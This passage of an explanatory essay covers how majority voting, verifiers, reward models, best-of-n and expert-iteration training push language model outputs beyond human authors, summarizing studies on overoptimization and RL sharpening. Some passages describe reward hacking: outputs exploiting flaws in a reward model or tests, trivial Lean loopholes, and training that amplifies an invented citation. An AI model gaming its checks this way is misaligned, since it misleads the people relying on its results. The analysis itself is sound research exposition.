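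*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes an alternative, which is to add up the probabilities of all the solutions that reach each answer and then sharpen the totals. Self-consistency is the limiting case. In the example above, raising 30 and 15 per cent to the fourth power makes the right answer 16 times as likely as the wrong one. But if the wrong answer starts with the larger total, this kind of sharpening favors the error too.

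### Errors that most samples share

Real authors do not make independent mistakes. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, which a majority vote will not always correct. If most people hold the same false belief about a question, that question is like the case with the 45 per cent error, however many people contributed to the training data.

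Even if the authors' mistakes were independent, the network can add errors of its own that affect all its samples, for example because it failed to learn a fact or tends to misread a certain kind of question. Drawing more samples shows more precisely which answer the network gives most often, but adds no new authors to the vote. In the extreme case, greedy decoding and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. A vote can't detect this, because the samples also agree when the model reliably answers a question correctly.

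Recent reasoning models still make such errors on competition mathematics. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three openly available models 150 problems from contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote of 16 samples was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect selector would have failed in the other 57 per cent. These models had training beyond the prediction of human text, so their shared errors need not come from human authors.

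Ma and Zhang then looked for a way to correct the vote. They produced eight more answers to each problem and replaced the vote's answer if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. This extra reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the result, and it never did when seven of the eight had to agree.

Programs written by the same model did better. When six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and changed no right ones to wrong. Evidently, a different way of working on a problem can avoid some of the errors that a model's written solutions share, though Ma and Zhang did not establish that running the programs caused the improvement.

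A second, more accurate model corrected up to 9 wrong votes per 100 cases. But combining its votes with the weaker model's 16 was never clearly better than having the more accurate model vote alone, even with only eight samples.

Voting can take a predictor past its typical author, and past its best author if the authors make different mistakes. It does not reach the level of all the authors' knowledge combined, because when most authors share an error, the vote repeats it even if a few authors know better. On such a question, any one of those few will beat the vote, no matter how many samples are counted.

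## How far can a checker carry the output?

A verifier checks each output separately, so it can find a correct answer that would lose a vote among the samples. Verifier filtering can continue drawing samples until one passes or the budget runs out. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes this from ranking methods such as best-of-n. A verifier can reject every candidate, whereas ranking returns one even if all of them are bad.

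### What different selectors can detect

A formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect verifier. Unless the checker has a bug, any proof it accepts does prove the theorem as written in the checker's formal language.

But the checker doesn't test whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all numbers x greater than 10, and by mistake also types the assumption that x is less than 5. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about such an x is trivially true, and Lean will accept a short, valid and useless proof. Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A search through thousands of samples may well find such a loophole, because the trivial proof is often the easiest one to write. Somebody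 therefore has to check the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They detect only the errors that show up on those inputs.

A reward model can score work that nobody knows how to write a test for, such as an explanation meant to be helpful. It usually learns from pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. Its scores are estimates and tend to be least reliable for outputs unlike those it learned from.

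A language model can also judge solutions, including its own, if a prompt asks whether they are correct. This works in any subject and needs no extra training. The model may catch a slip in arithmetic, but if its mistake came from a false fact it had learned, it will probably approve the mistake for the same reason. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, further reasoning by the same model hardly ever corrected a wrong vote.

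People are more reliable than automatic selectors at noticing when an answer misses the point of the question. But nobody can read 10,000 solutions carefully, and a confident, well-written mistake can persuade a reader who doesn't know the subject.

Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that use verifiers. They class only the proof checkers, used in eight of the papers, as free of false acceptances. They class unit tests and language model judges as imperfect.

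### When checking is easier than producing

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on takes 24 divisions to reach 89, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Finding a solution can mean searching through many candidates, but a candidate can be checked without looking at the others. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

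Checking an output can stop being easier than producing it when the claim is that something is the best, or that it always works. A delivery company can easily check that a route is under 100 kilometres long, but it may have to solve the problem again to confirm that no shorter route exists. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Finding out whether a business plan works may take years, and checking every claim in a historical essay can take as long as the original research.

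When an output is hard to check, one remedy is to require the network to supply more with it. A bare claim that a theorem is true may be very hard to check, but a formal proof of it is easy. Acceptable samples then become rarer, because the network has to write the proof as well.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Suppose a share p of a network's samples is right, and the verifier accepts right samples at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Among all the samples, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1−p)f is wrong and accepted. An accepted sample is therefore right with probability

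pt / (pt + (1−p)f).

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Take p = 0.001, t = 1 and f = 0.01, so that the verifier accepts every right sample and one wrong sample in a hundred. Out of 100,000 samples, all 100 right ones pass, but so do 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. About 9 per cent of the accepted samples are right, and drawing a million samples leaves that share unchanged because it multiplies both counts by ten. A program that stops at the first accepted sample stops after about 91 draws on average, but the first right sample takes 1,000 draws on average.

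Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that a sample is right by t/f, which here raises them from 1:999 to 100:999. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 bits of selection, while singling out one solution in a thousand takes about 10 bits.

A better verifier and a better network can make up for each other. If the verifier accepts every right sample, the share of accepted samples that are right is as follows:

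| Wrong samples accepted | If 1 sample in 1,000 is right | If 1 sample in 100 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

False rejections do less harm. If a verifier never accepts a wrong sample but rejects half of the right ones, the program only has to draw twice as many samples.

Running the same tests again doesn't help, because a program that passed them once will normally pass them again. A second set of tests with the same error rate would reduce f from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 if the two sets missed errors independently. In practice, both sets are likely to miss some of the same unusual cases.

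### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with limited tests. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and counted an accepted program as correct only if it also passed the added ones. For most models they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

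Some accepted programs failed on ordinary inputs. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs couldn't handle an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. The formula predicts this even when t and f are the same for every model, because a weaker model has a smaller p. For some of the weaker models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Such a model could not match GPT-4o by sampling more, because even unlimited sampling only guarantees a program that passes the tests.

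Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90 per cent of the accepted programs were correct.

They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison, even ignoring the compute used for sampling. When errors did enough harm, it was best not to use a weak model at all. When they did less harm, the best limit was much higher for some models than for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

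Later attempts are riskier because the easy problems are usually solved early. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.001, while the verifier has t = 1 and f = 0.01 as before. A sample accepted on the first draw is right 97 per cent of the time. But after ten rejections the problem is almost certainly hard, and a sample accepted on the eleventh draw is right only 13 per cent of the time. An eleventh draw is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a seventh of the benefit from a right one.

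These figures come from short tasks, tests written by people, and models from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models and better tests would reduce false acceptances, but more samples alone would not.

### Why the highest score can mislead

When a reward model selects the output, taking more samples can make the result worse, even on a single problem. An output can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. With more samples, an output needs a higher score to be selected, so the selected output is more likely to be one the reward model overrates.

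In the mildest case, quality and scoring error are independent and both follow a bell curve. The winner's lead over the average score then splits between real quality and error in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the lead is real, and the top-scoring of 1,000 samples is about 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 3.2 for a perfect selector. More samples still improve quality, but by less than they raise the winning score.

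Rare but large errors are worse. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an invented citation that earns it the highest possible score. Best-of-n returns such an output about 1 per cent of the time with 100 samples, about 10 per cent with 1,000, about 63 per cent with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000.

Researchers had often seen this decline but had little precise data on it when Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then selected the outputs that a smaller model scored highest and checked how the large model, their standard of true quality, scored them.

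True quality first rose with n and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected and the ordinary outputs, the gain in quality was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

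Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using a larger network to write the outputs reduced the gain from selection but barely changed the divergence at which quality peaked. Gao and colleagues point out that bell-shaped, independent errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors true quality always rises with the score. Since a network set the standard of quality, the study doesn't show how many samples are too many when people judge the results.

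More human comparisons should make a reward model safe to use with more samples, but the gains come slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyze a simplified case in which the quality of outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a comparison of two outputs reveals nothing about any third. If a selector has learned from M comparisons and K is the KL divergence, its average gain is at most

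σ√(2·min{K, log(1+2M)}).

The limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. The selector has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

Real reward models generalize to new outputs, but their improvement was similarly slow in one experiment. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter network, then tested the models on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples each. The highest true quality that best-of-n reached grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted almost equally well.

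### Is best-of-n a good way to use a flawed score?

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-n is not the best way to select outputs with an imperfect reward model. They assume that the squared difference between the model's score and true quality is small on average over the network's ordinary outputs, and call this average ε². They judge a selection method by the average true quality of the outputs it returns.

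A reward model can have a small average error and still make large errors on rare outputs. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and suppose the model overrates one output in 2,500 by 0.5 and scores all the others correctly. The average squared error is 0.25/2,500 = 0.0001, so ε is only 0.01. Yet if we use the model to pick the best of 2,500 samples, those samples will include an overrated output 63 per cent of the time.

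Huang and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from such errors grows like ε√n, while the loss from having too few good outputs to choose from shrinks roughly like 1/n. The best choice of n leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3), while the smallest loss any method can guarantee is of order ε. When ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors.

Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by up to n. The pessimistic variant caps this factor at a value fixed by a setting, whatever n is. It calculates a threshold from the scores of n samples, accepts samples with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed the threshold, and returns the first one accepted. With the right setting, its loss is of order ε, and this guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. But the right setting depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which a user may not know.

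The experiments gave the pessimistic variant only modest support. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft. With the smallest of four reward models, taking the best of 8,192 samples lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic variant raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the pessimistic variant by 12.4 per cent. Many differences across the tests were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the pessimistic variant because the researchers tuned its setting but kept n fixed. They suspect best-of-n did well because the answers were simply right or wrong. Their theory also predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal in that case.

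Sriraman and Block instead assume that the reward model rarely puts two ordinary outputs in the wrong order, and they judge a method by its win rate against ordinary samples. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so accuracy on comparisons is a natural measure. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error, but it doesn't change this accuracy or the output that best-of-n picks.

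Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its worst-case loss from misranked outputs grows roughly in proportion to n, so too many samples can still ruin the result. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from a fixed top share of the samples, such as the best 1 per cent. With 1,000 samples the program picks from the top 10, and with 10,000 from the top 100, so additional samples don't make the selection more extreme. They also prove that the pessimistic variant can do far worse than this method when win rate is the goal.

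The two sets of theorems are compatible, because a reward model that rarely misorders a pair can still lead to low average quality. Win rate depends only on which of two outputs is better, not on how much better it is. A program that is slightly slower than usual and a program that deletes a customer's data both count as one loss against an ordinary program, but the second lowers average quality far more. Sriraman and Block's result therefore strongly supports using best-of-n to choose the most pleasing of several chat answers, but gives weaker support for using it on tasks where a rare output can do great damage.

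### What replaces the author ceiling

With selection, the limit on the output depends on the selector and on what the network can propose, rather than on the ability of the human authors. Lean would accept a proof that the authors could not have found even by pooling their knowledge, but the network has to write that proof within the budget. People can often recognize work better than their own, so a human selector can pick outputs from a predictor that are better than its best author's work, until the person can no longer tell good work from bad. A reward model trained on human preferences has much the same limit and adds errors of its own.

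The human authors' skill still matters because it affects how often a predictor's samples are right. That rate in turn affects how far anyone can trust an answer that an imperfect verifier has accepted.

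## What happens when selected outputs become training data?

Best-of-n and verifier filtering leave the network as it was, so the thousandth problem costs as many samples as the first. A developer can avoid this by training the network on the outputs that the selector chose, so that it produces similar ones directly. Training a network to produce directly what a costlier procedure produced is known as distillation. Expert iteration repeats distillation in a loop:

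1. The network proposes outputs, such as moves in a game or solutions to a problem.
2. A program searches among the proposals, or simply samples many of them.
3. A selector picks the best results.
4. The developer trains the network on those results.
5. The loop starts again with the trained network.

The loop can keep improving because a better network also makes the search better, so the network has something new to learn in each round. Paul Christiano's safety proposal, amplification, has the same structure but replaces the search with a person assisted by copies of the model.

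### From board games to language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which two players place stones to connect opposite sides of the board. Its search program used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of games from the current position, spends more simulations on moves that have done well, and plays the move it explored most. The researchers trained a network to predict how the search would divide 10,000 simulations among the possible moves. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so the two were about equally strong.

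The network then guided a new search towards promising moves. The guided search won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent. The guided search could then train a better network, and the cycle could repeat. Late in training, the networks alone comfortably beat the guided searches of earlier rounds. The final program won 75 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, then the latest public version of a program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009.

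In each round, the strength of the search limits the network that imitates it, but the search gets stronger from round to round. The training used no human games, so there were no human authors whose skill could limit the network, and the rules of Hex determined who had won.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, used an independently developed version of the same loop. It played millions of games against itself with 1,600 simulations per move, and its developers trained one network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the winner of each game. They used a new network for further games only if it beat the current one. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, whereas an earlier AlphaGo had started from a network trained on 30 million positions from human expert games. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion. Google DeepMind (2017) attributed its strength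 to no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

Language models usually go through a simpler loop, without tree search. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write one chain of thought per question, kept those that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the newly trained model. Rejection sampling fine-tuning samples many solutions per problem, keeps the correct ones and trains on them once. ReST-EM, from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), does the same for several rounds, starting training from the base model each time.

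A model with 6 billion parameters trained with STaR scored 72.5 per cent on a multiple-choice test of common sense, while a model 30 times as large, trained to answer without reasoning, scored 73.0 per cent. Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on competition mathematics and programming with Google's PaLM 2 models. The models improved considerably more when trained on their own correct solutions than when trained on solutions written by people.

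### Ten bits of selection in five rounds

Suppose the selector always ranks outputs correctly and the network learns to imitate the winners perfectly. One sample from the original network falls below its quantile q with probability q, and the best of n samples does so with probability q^n, because all n must fall below it. After training on the winners, a single sample from the new network falls below that same quantile with probability q^n. The best of n samples from the new network does so with probability (q^n)^n = q^(n²), the same as the best of n² samples from the original network. After k rounds of training, one sample is as good as the best of n^k samples from the original network.

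Five rounds with n = 4 are equivalent to taking the best of 4^5 = 1,024 samples, or 10 bits of selection, but the user now draws only one sample.

The loop also requires fewer samples during training. Collecting 10,000 winners, each the best of 1,024 samples, would take about 10 million samples. Five rounds of collecting 10,000 winners, each the best of four, take only 200,000, although the developer also has to train the network five times. As with step-by-step selection, the sample counts from each round add up instead of multiplying, because training preserves each round's gains.

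*BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation; Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this calculation. The network learns to imitate the best of two or four samples from a fixed copy of itself, and a newer copy replaces the old one at intervals. In news summarization, training towards the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from the original network soon stopped raising the reward, while replacing the copy at intervals kept raising it. The two methods reached about the same reward for a given KL divergence from the original network.

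Real training falls short of perfect imitation, partly because the training data are finite. If the best possible answer to a prompt has a probability of one in a million, ten rounds of best-of-4 with perfect imitation would raise it to about 65 per cent. But if the first round collects 100,000 winners for this prompt from 400,000 samples, the answer has only a one-in-three chance of appearing among those samples. If it doesn't appear, the network can become more likely to write it only by learning from similar answers.

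### Problems that no sample solves

If a pass-or-fail verifier rejects every sample for a problem, the round yields no training example for that problem.

Suppose a developer draws 100 samples for each of 1,000 problems. Half the problems are easy, with one sample in two correct, and half are hard, with one in 100,000 correct. The developer would get about 25,000 correct solutions to the easy problems and most likely none to the hard ones. Repeating the round with the same network would hardly help, because solving a single hard problem takes 100,000 samples on average.

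Progress on the hard problems then has to come from generalization. If the easy and hard problems share some steps, training on the easy ones may raise the chance that a single sample solves a hard one to, say, 1 in 100. In the next round, about 63 per cent of the hard problems would have at least one correct solution among 100 samples, and the network could learn from these directly. If training on the easy solutions doesn't help with the hard problems, the loop stalls.

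Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit and tried to get around it by giving the model the correct answer as a hint and having it write reasoning that led to that answer. They removed the hint before training, so the examples looked as if the model had solved the problems unaided. The model's accuracy at adding two numbers with one to five digits reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds. Before training, it had added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. Training directly on 10,000 problems with answers but no reasoning gave 76.3 per cent.

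Hints can also produce bad training data, because a model that already knows the answer can write an argument that doesn't support it. In preliminary experiments by Singh and colleagues, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, so ReST-EM doesn't use them.

### Reinforcement learning on verified answers

Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the aim is to maximize the average of r over the network's own samples. The direction in which to change the weights, the gradient, is the average of

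r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y|x),

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to output y for problem x, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises it fastest. Wrong samples contribute nothing because their r is zero. What remains is ordinary training on the correct samples, as in expert iteration. Zelikman and colleagues accordingly describe STaR as an approximation to this kind of reinforcement learning.

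Expert iteration draws new samples less often than standard reinforcement learning. It collects a large batch from one version of the network and trains on it many times, while standard reinforcement learning samples from the latest version after every few updates. Singh and colleagues chose the batch approach because constant resampling takes a lot of computation with very large networks.

Reinforcement learning can also use the wrong answers. Many methods take each sample's reward and subtract the average reward of all samples for the same problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If two of eight samples are right, the average is 0.25, so each right sample counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the right outputs and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every sample counts for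 zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. This skips problems the network has already mastered, but it also means that a pass-or-fail reward gives reinforcement learning no more direct help with an unsolved problem than it gives expert iteration.

### Reaching the same outputs by selecting or by training

Training on a reward usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original network. The training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original network gives output y the probability π₀(y), the ideal result gives it a probability proportional to

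π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Best-of-n sampling gives an output y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·q^(n−1), where q is the output's quantile. KL-regularized reinforcement learning gives it a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The two are identical if r is log q and β is 1/(n−1), because exp((n−1)·log q) = q^(n−1). A larger n is then equivalent to a weaker penalty. Sessa and colleagues prove that the two distributions match and add a correction for ties.

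With log q as the reward, moving an output from the 1st to the 2nd percentile raises the reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. Imitating best-of-n therefore rewards avoiding bad outputs more than finding excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues suspect that this makes it less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the selector.

Gui and colleagues used q itself as the reward instead of its logarithm. A model trained ideally on this reward would have the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence, and best-of-n nearly matches that win rate.

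But training may not reach this ideal result. Gui and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the best of eight samples for each prompt, and it improved only slightly. Their own method, BoNBoN, combines this objective with a second one, which makes the best sample more likely relative to the worst. The second objective isn't enough alone, because training can achieve it while making both samples less likely, which in practice favored very long answers. In one comparison, BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85 per cent, close to the 89 per cent that taking the best of eight gives in theory. Two standard methods of training on preferences changed the outputs much more at comparable win rates, in some cases nearly doubling their length. An existing reward model judged the outputs, so these win rates don't show how often people would prefer them.

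The same distribution of outputs can thus come from an unchanged network with an external selector or from a network with changed weights and no selector, though the outputs alone don't reveal what the changed network computes. An external verifier checks every output before the user receives it. If the trained network imitates the selected outputs imperfectly, its single sample may contain an error that the verifier would have caught. Developers can combine training with external selection by sampling from the trained network and filtering again.

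### When training works better than selecting

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches mathematically on the simplified task of writing strings of T bits. In one, a network learns from n correct strings by predicting each next bit. In the other, a reward model learns from n strings written by the original network and marked right or wrong, then selects the best of N new samples.

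Training works better than best-of-N if the network can represent the correct rule exactly and the example strings all follow it. When only the last bit has to be correct, the error bound for best-of-N grows in proportion to the string length T, while the bound for training grows only with log T. Lengthening the strings from 100 to 10,000 bits multiplies T by 100 but only doubles log T. One intuitive reason for the difference is that a correct string contains every intermediate step, whereas checking only the last bit doesn't show which step went wrong. If the whole string has to be correct, both bounds contain log T and the advantage of training largely disappears.

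If the network can't represent the rule exactly, training can fail completely. During training, the network always continues a correct beginning, but in use it continues its own output, which may contain a mistake. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which one available setting of the network gets every last bit right, yet training picks another that gets every last bit wrong. Best-of-N still works to some extent in such cases if the reward model is reasonably accurate and the original network is right often enough. It can also need fewer examples when the correct strings in the training data vary at random.

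They conclude that training should become the better choice as networks become more flexible, especially for long outputs. But the theorem assumes a supply of correct examples from outside. In expert iteration, the network has to produce them itself, so a task it almost never solves may not yield enough examples for training to be the better choice.

### What can go wrong over many rounds

Training a network repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs tends to make it worse, a process called model collapse. Sampling alone can remove rare material. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts and each round trains on 1,000 texts from the previous network, the fact has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first round's texts. If it is missing, a network that imitated those texts perfectly would never write it again. Imperfect imitation adds new mistakes, which the next network learns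 as if they were correct.

A reliable verifier stops wrong answers from accumulating in this way, because it removes each round's mistakes before the next round of training. But it doesn't prevent the loss of variety. Suppose a network uses three correct methods on a problem, in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its correct solutions. The verifier accepts all three, so with unlimited data their shares would stay the same. If each round keeps only ten correct solutions, though, there is a 35 per cent chance that the first ten don't include the rarest method. The chance that two correct solutions use different methods starts at 54 per cent. If the network imitates its training data perfectly, that chance falls by a tenth per round on average, to 19 per cent after ten rounds.

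Ranking narrows the outputs even with unlimited data. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that as n grows, best-of-n ends up drawing only from the outputs with the highest possible reward. Repeated rounds of training with a small n have the same effect, and even answers only slightly worse than the best disappear. Further selection then gains little because the samples are so alike.

Mixing the original human text into every round keeps rare material in the training data. STaR and ReST-EM instead restart each round's training from the original model, which limits how far the weights drift. Singh and colleagues found that restarting worked about as well as continuing from the previous round's model on the task itself, and much better on other tasks.

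Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved both pass@k and majority voting, so a few rounds evidently did not remove all useful variety. The gains did shrink after a couple of rounds, which they think may be due to overfitting on a small set of training problems (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming). We therefore can't infer much from their results about what dozens of rounds would do.

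An imperfect verifier accepts some errors, and the loop then teaches them to the network. Suppose the verifier checks only the final answers to questions with five options, and the model reasons soundly 40 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random. A fifth of the guesses are right, which adds 12 per cent of all samples to the 40 per cent that are sound. The verifier therefore accepts 52 per cent of samples, and 23 per cent of those contain unsound reasoning. Training on the accepted solutions teaches the network both kinds of reasoning.

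More rounds with the same verifier don't correct this. In the earlier example, only about 9 per cent of the samples the verifier accepted were right. If that verifier is a fixed set of tests and the new network imitates the accepted samples perfectly, all of its samples will pass but still only about 9 per cent will be right, so a second round changes nothing.

A flawed score is worse, because each round moves the network further towards whatever the score overrates. Take the reward model that gives its highest score to an invented citation, which one ordinary output in 10,000 contains. With perfect imitation, rounds of best-of-4 have this effect:

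| Rounds of training | Equivalent n | Outputs with the invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 34% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 81% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 99.9% |

After three rounds, a person reading 100 outputs would probably find nothing wrong. Five rounds later, almost every output contains the flaw, and the reward model's scores have risen throughout. The repeated method of Sessa and colleagues doesn't require choosing n in advance, so someone has to decide when to stop, using a measure of quality that the training doesn't optimize. Another remedy is to collect new human judgments of the current network's outputs between rounds and retrain the reward model on them, because its original training data contained hardly any examples of the flaw.

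## Does training on selected outputs reach solutions that sampling could not?

Training on verified successes makes a network produce correct solutions more often. It may only sharpen the network, raising the probability of solutions that would already have appeared among a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Or it may expand what the network can do, adding solutions that it would practically never have produced. If training only sharpens, anyone with the original network, a reliable checker and enough computing time can get the same solutions without the extra training.

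A language model gives every text some probability, however small, so sampling could in principle produce any solution. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore count a problem as within a model's reach only if the chance of solving it with one sample exceeds a chosen threshold.

### How pass@k separates sharpening from expansion

Researchers compare a model before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k samples. Suppose training raises the chance of solving one problem from 1 to 50 per cent per sample. With 512 samples, the starting model solves it 99 per cent of the time, so the trained model has almost no lead. Suppose training raises the chance on another problem from one in a million to 1 per cent. With 512 samples, the trained model solves it 99 per cent of the time and the starting model 0.05 per cent. A lead that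 disappears at large k therefore indicates sharpening, and one that persists indicates expansion, at least for that number of samples.

The method can miss a model's ability to solve a problem, since a model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of about 1 per cent. Chance also produces apparent gains and losses. If both models solve a problem once in 256 samples on average, there is a 23 per cent chance that only the trained model solves it within 256 samples, and the same chance that only the starting model does.

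As k grows, more problems are solved by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23 per cent of the problems right with 256 guesses each and 64 per cent with 1,024. Pass@k also counts only whether a problem was solved, so it misses new methods for problems the starting model could already solve.

### Starting models that catch up

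In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made an influential case for sharpening. They compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on verified answers. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They drew 128 samples per problem on easier sets and up to 1,024 on harder ones.

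The trained models were better with one sample, but the base models overtook them when k, the number of samples, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems of 2024 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with images, where the starting models had already received some training beyond pretraining.

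Coverage fell even on the problems used for training. After 450 training steps on olympiad-level mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on those problems had risen from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, but its pass@256 had fallen from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent. On held-out problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which improved from random play. A language model has vastly more options at each step than a Go player, so random exploration would almost never earn a reward. Training therefore has to start from what the pretrained model tends to write, and samples that differ greatly from this are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

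By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, rather than on its own outputs, scored higher than its base model at every k.

Not all of their detailed results support this conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of the trained models matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out olympiad problems. On MATH500, an easier set, all six exceeded it by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These differences are too small to show that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, but they don't show the base model overtaking the trained ones either.

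### Did the base models guess?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits base models for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, using a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every K up to 1,024.

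Wen and colleagues also explain why this training should improve the reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. Suppose a share p of a model's samples reason correctly and reach the right answer with probability α, while the others reach it with probability β. The average reward is then pα + (1−p)β. The expected reward of a sample with correct reasoning is (1−p)(α−β) above this average, and that of a sample with faulty reasoning is p(α−β) below it.

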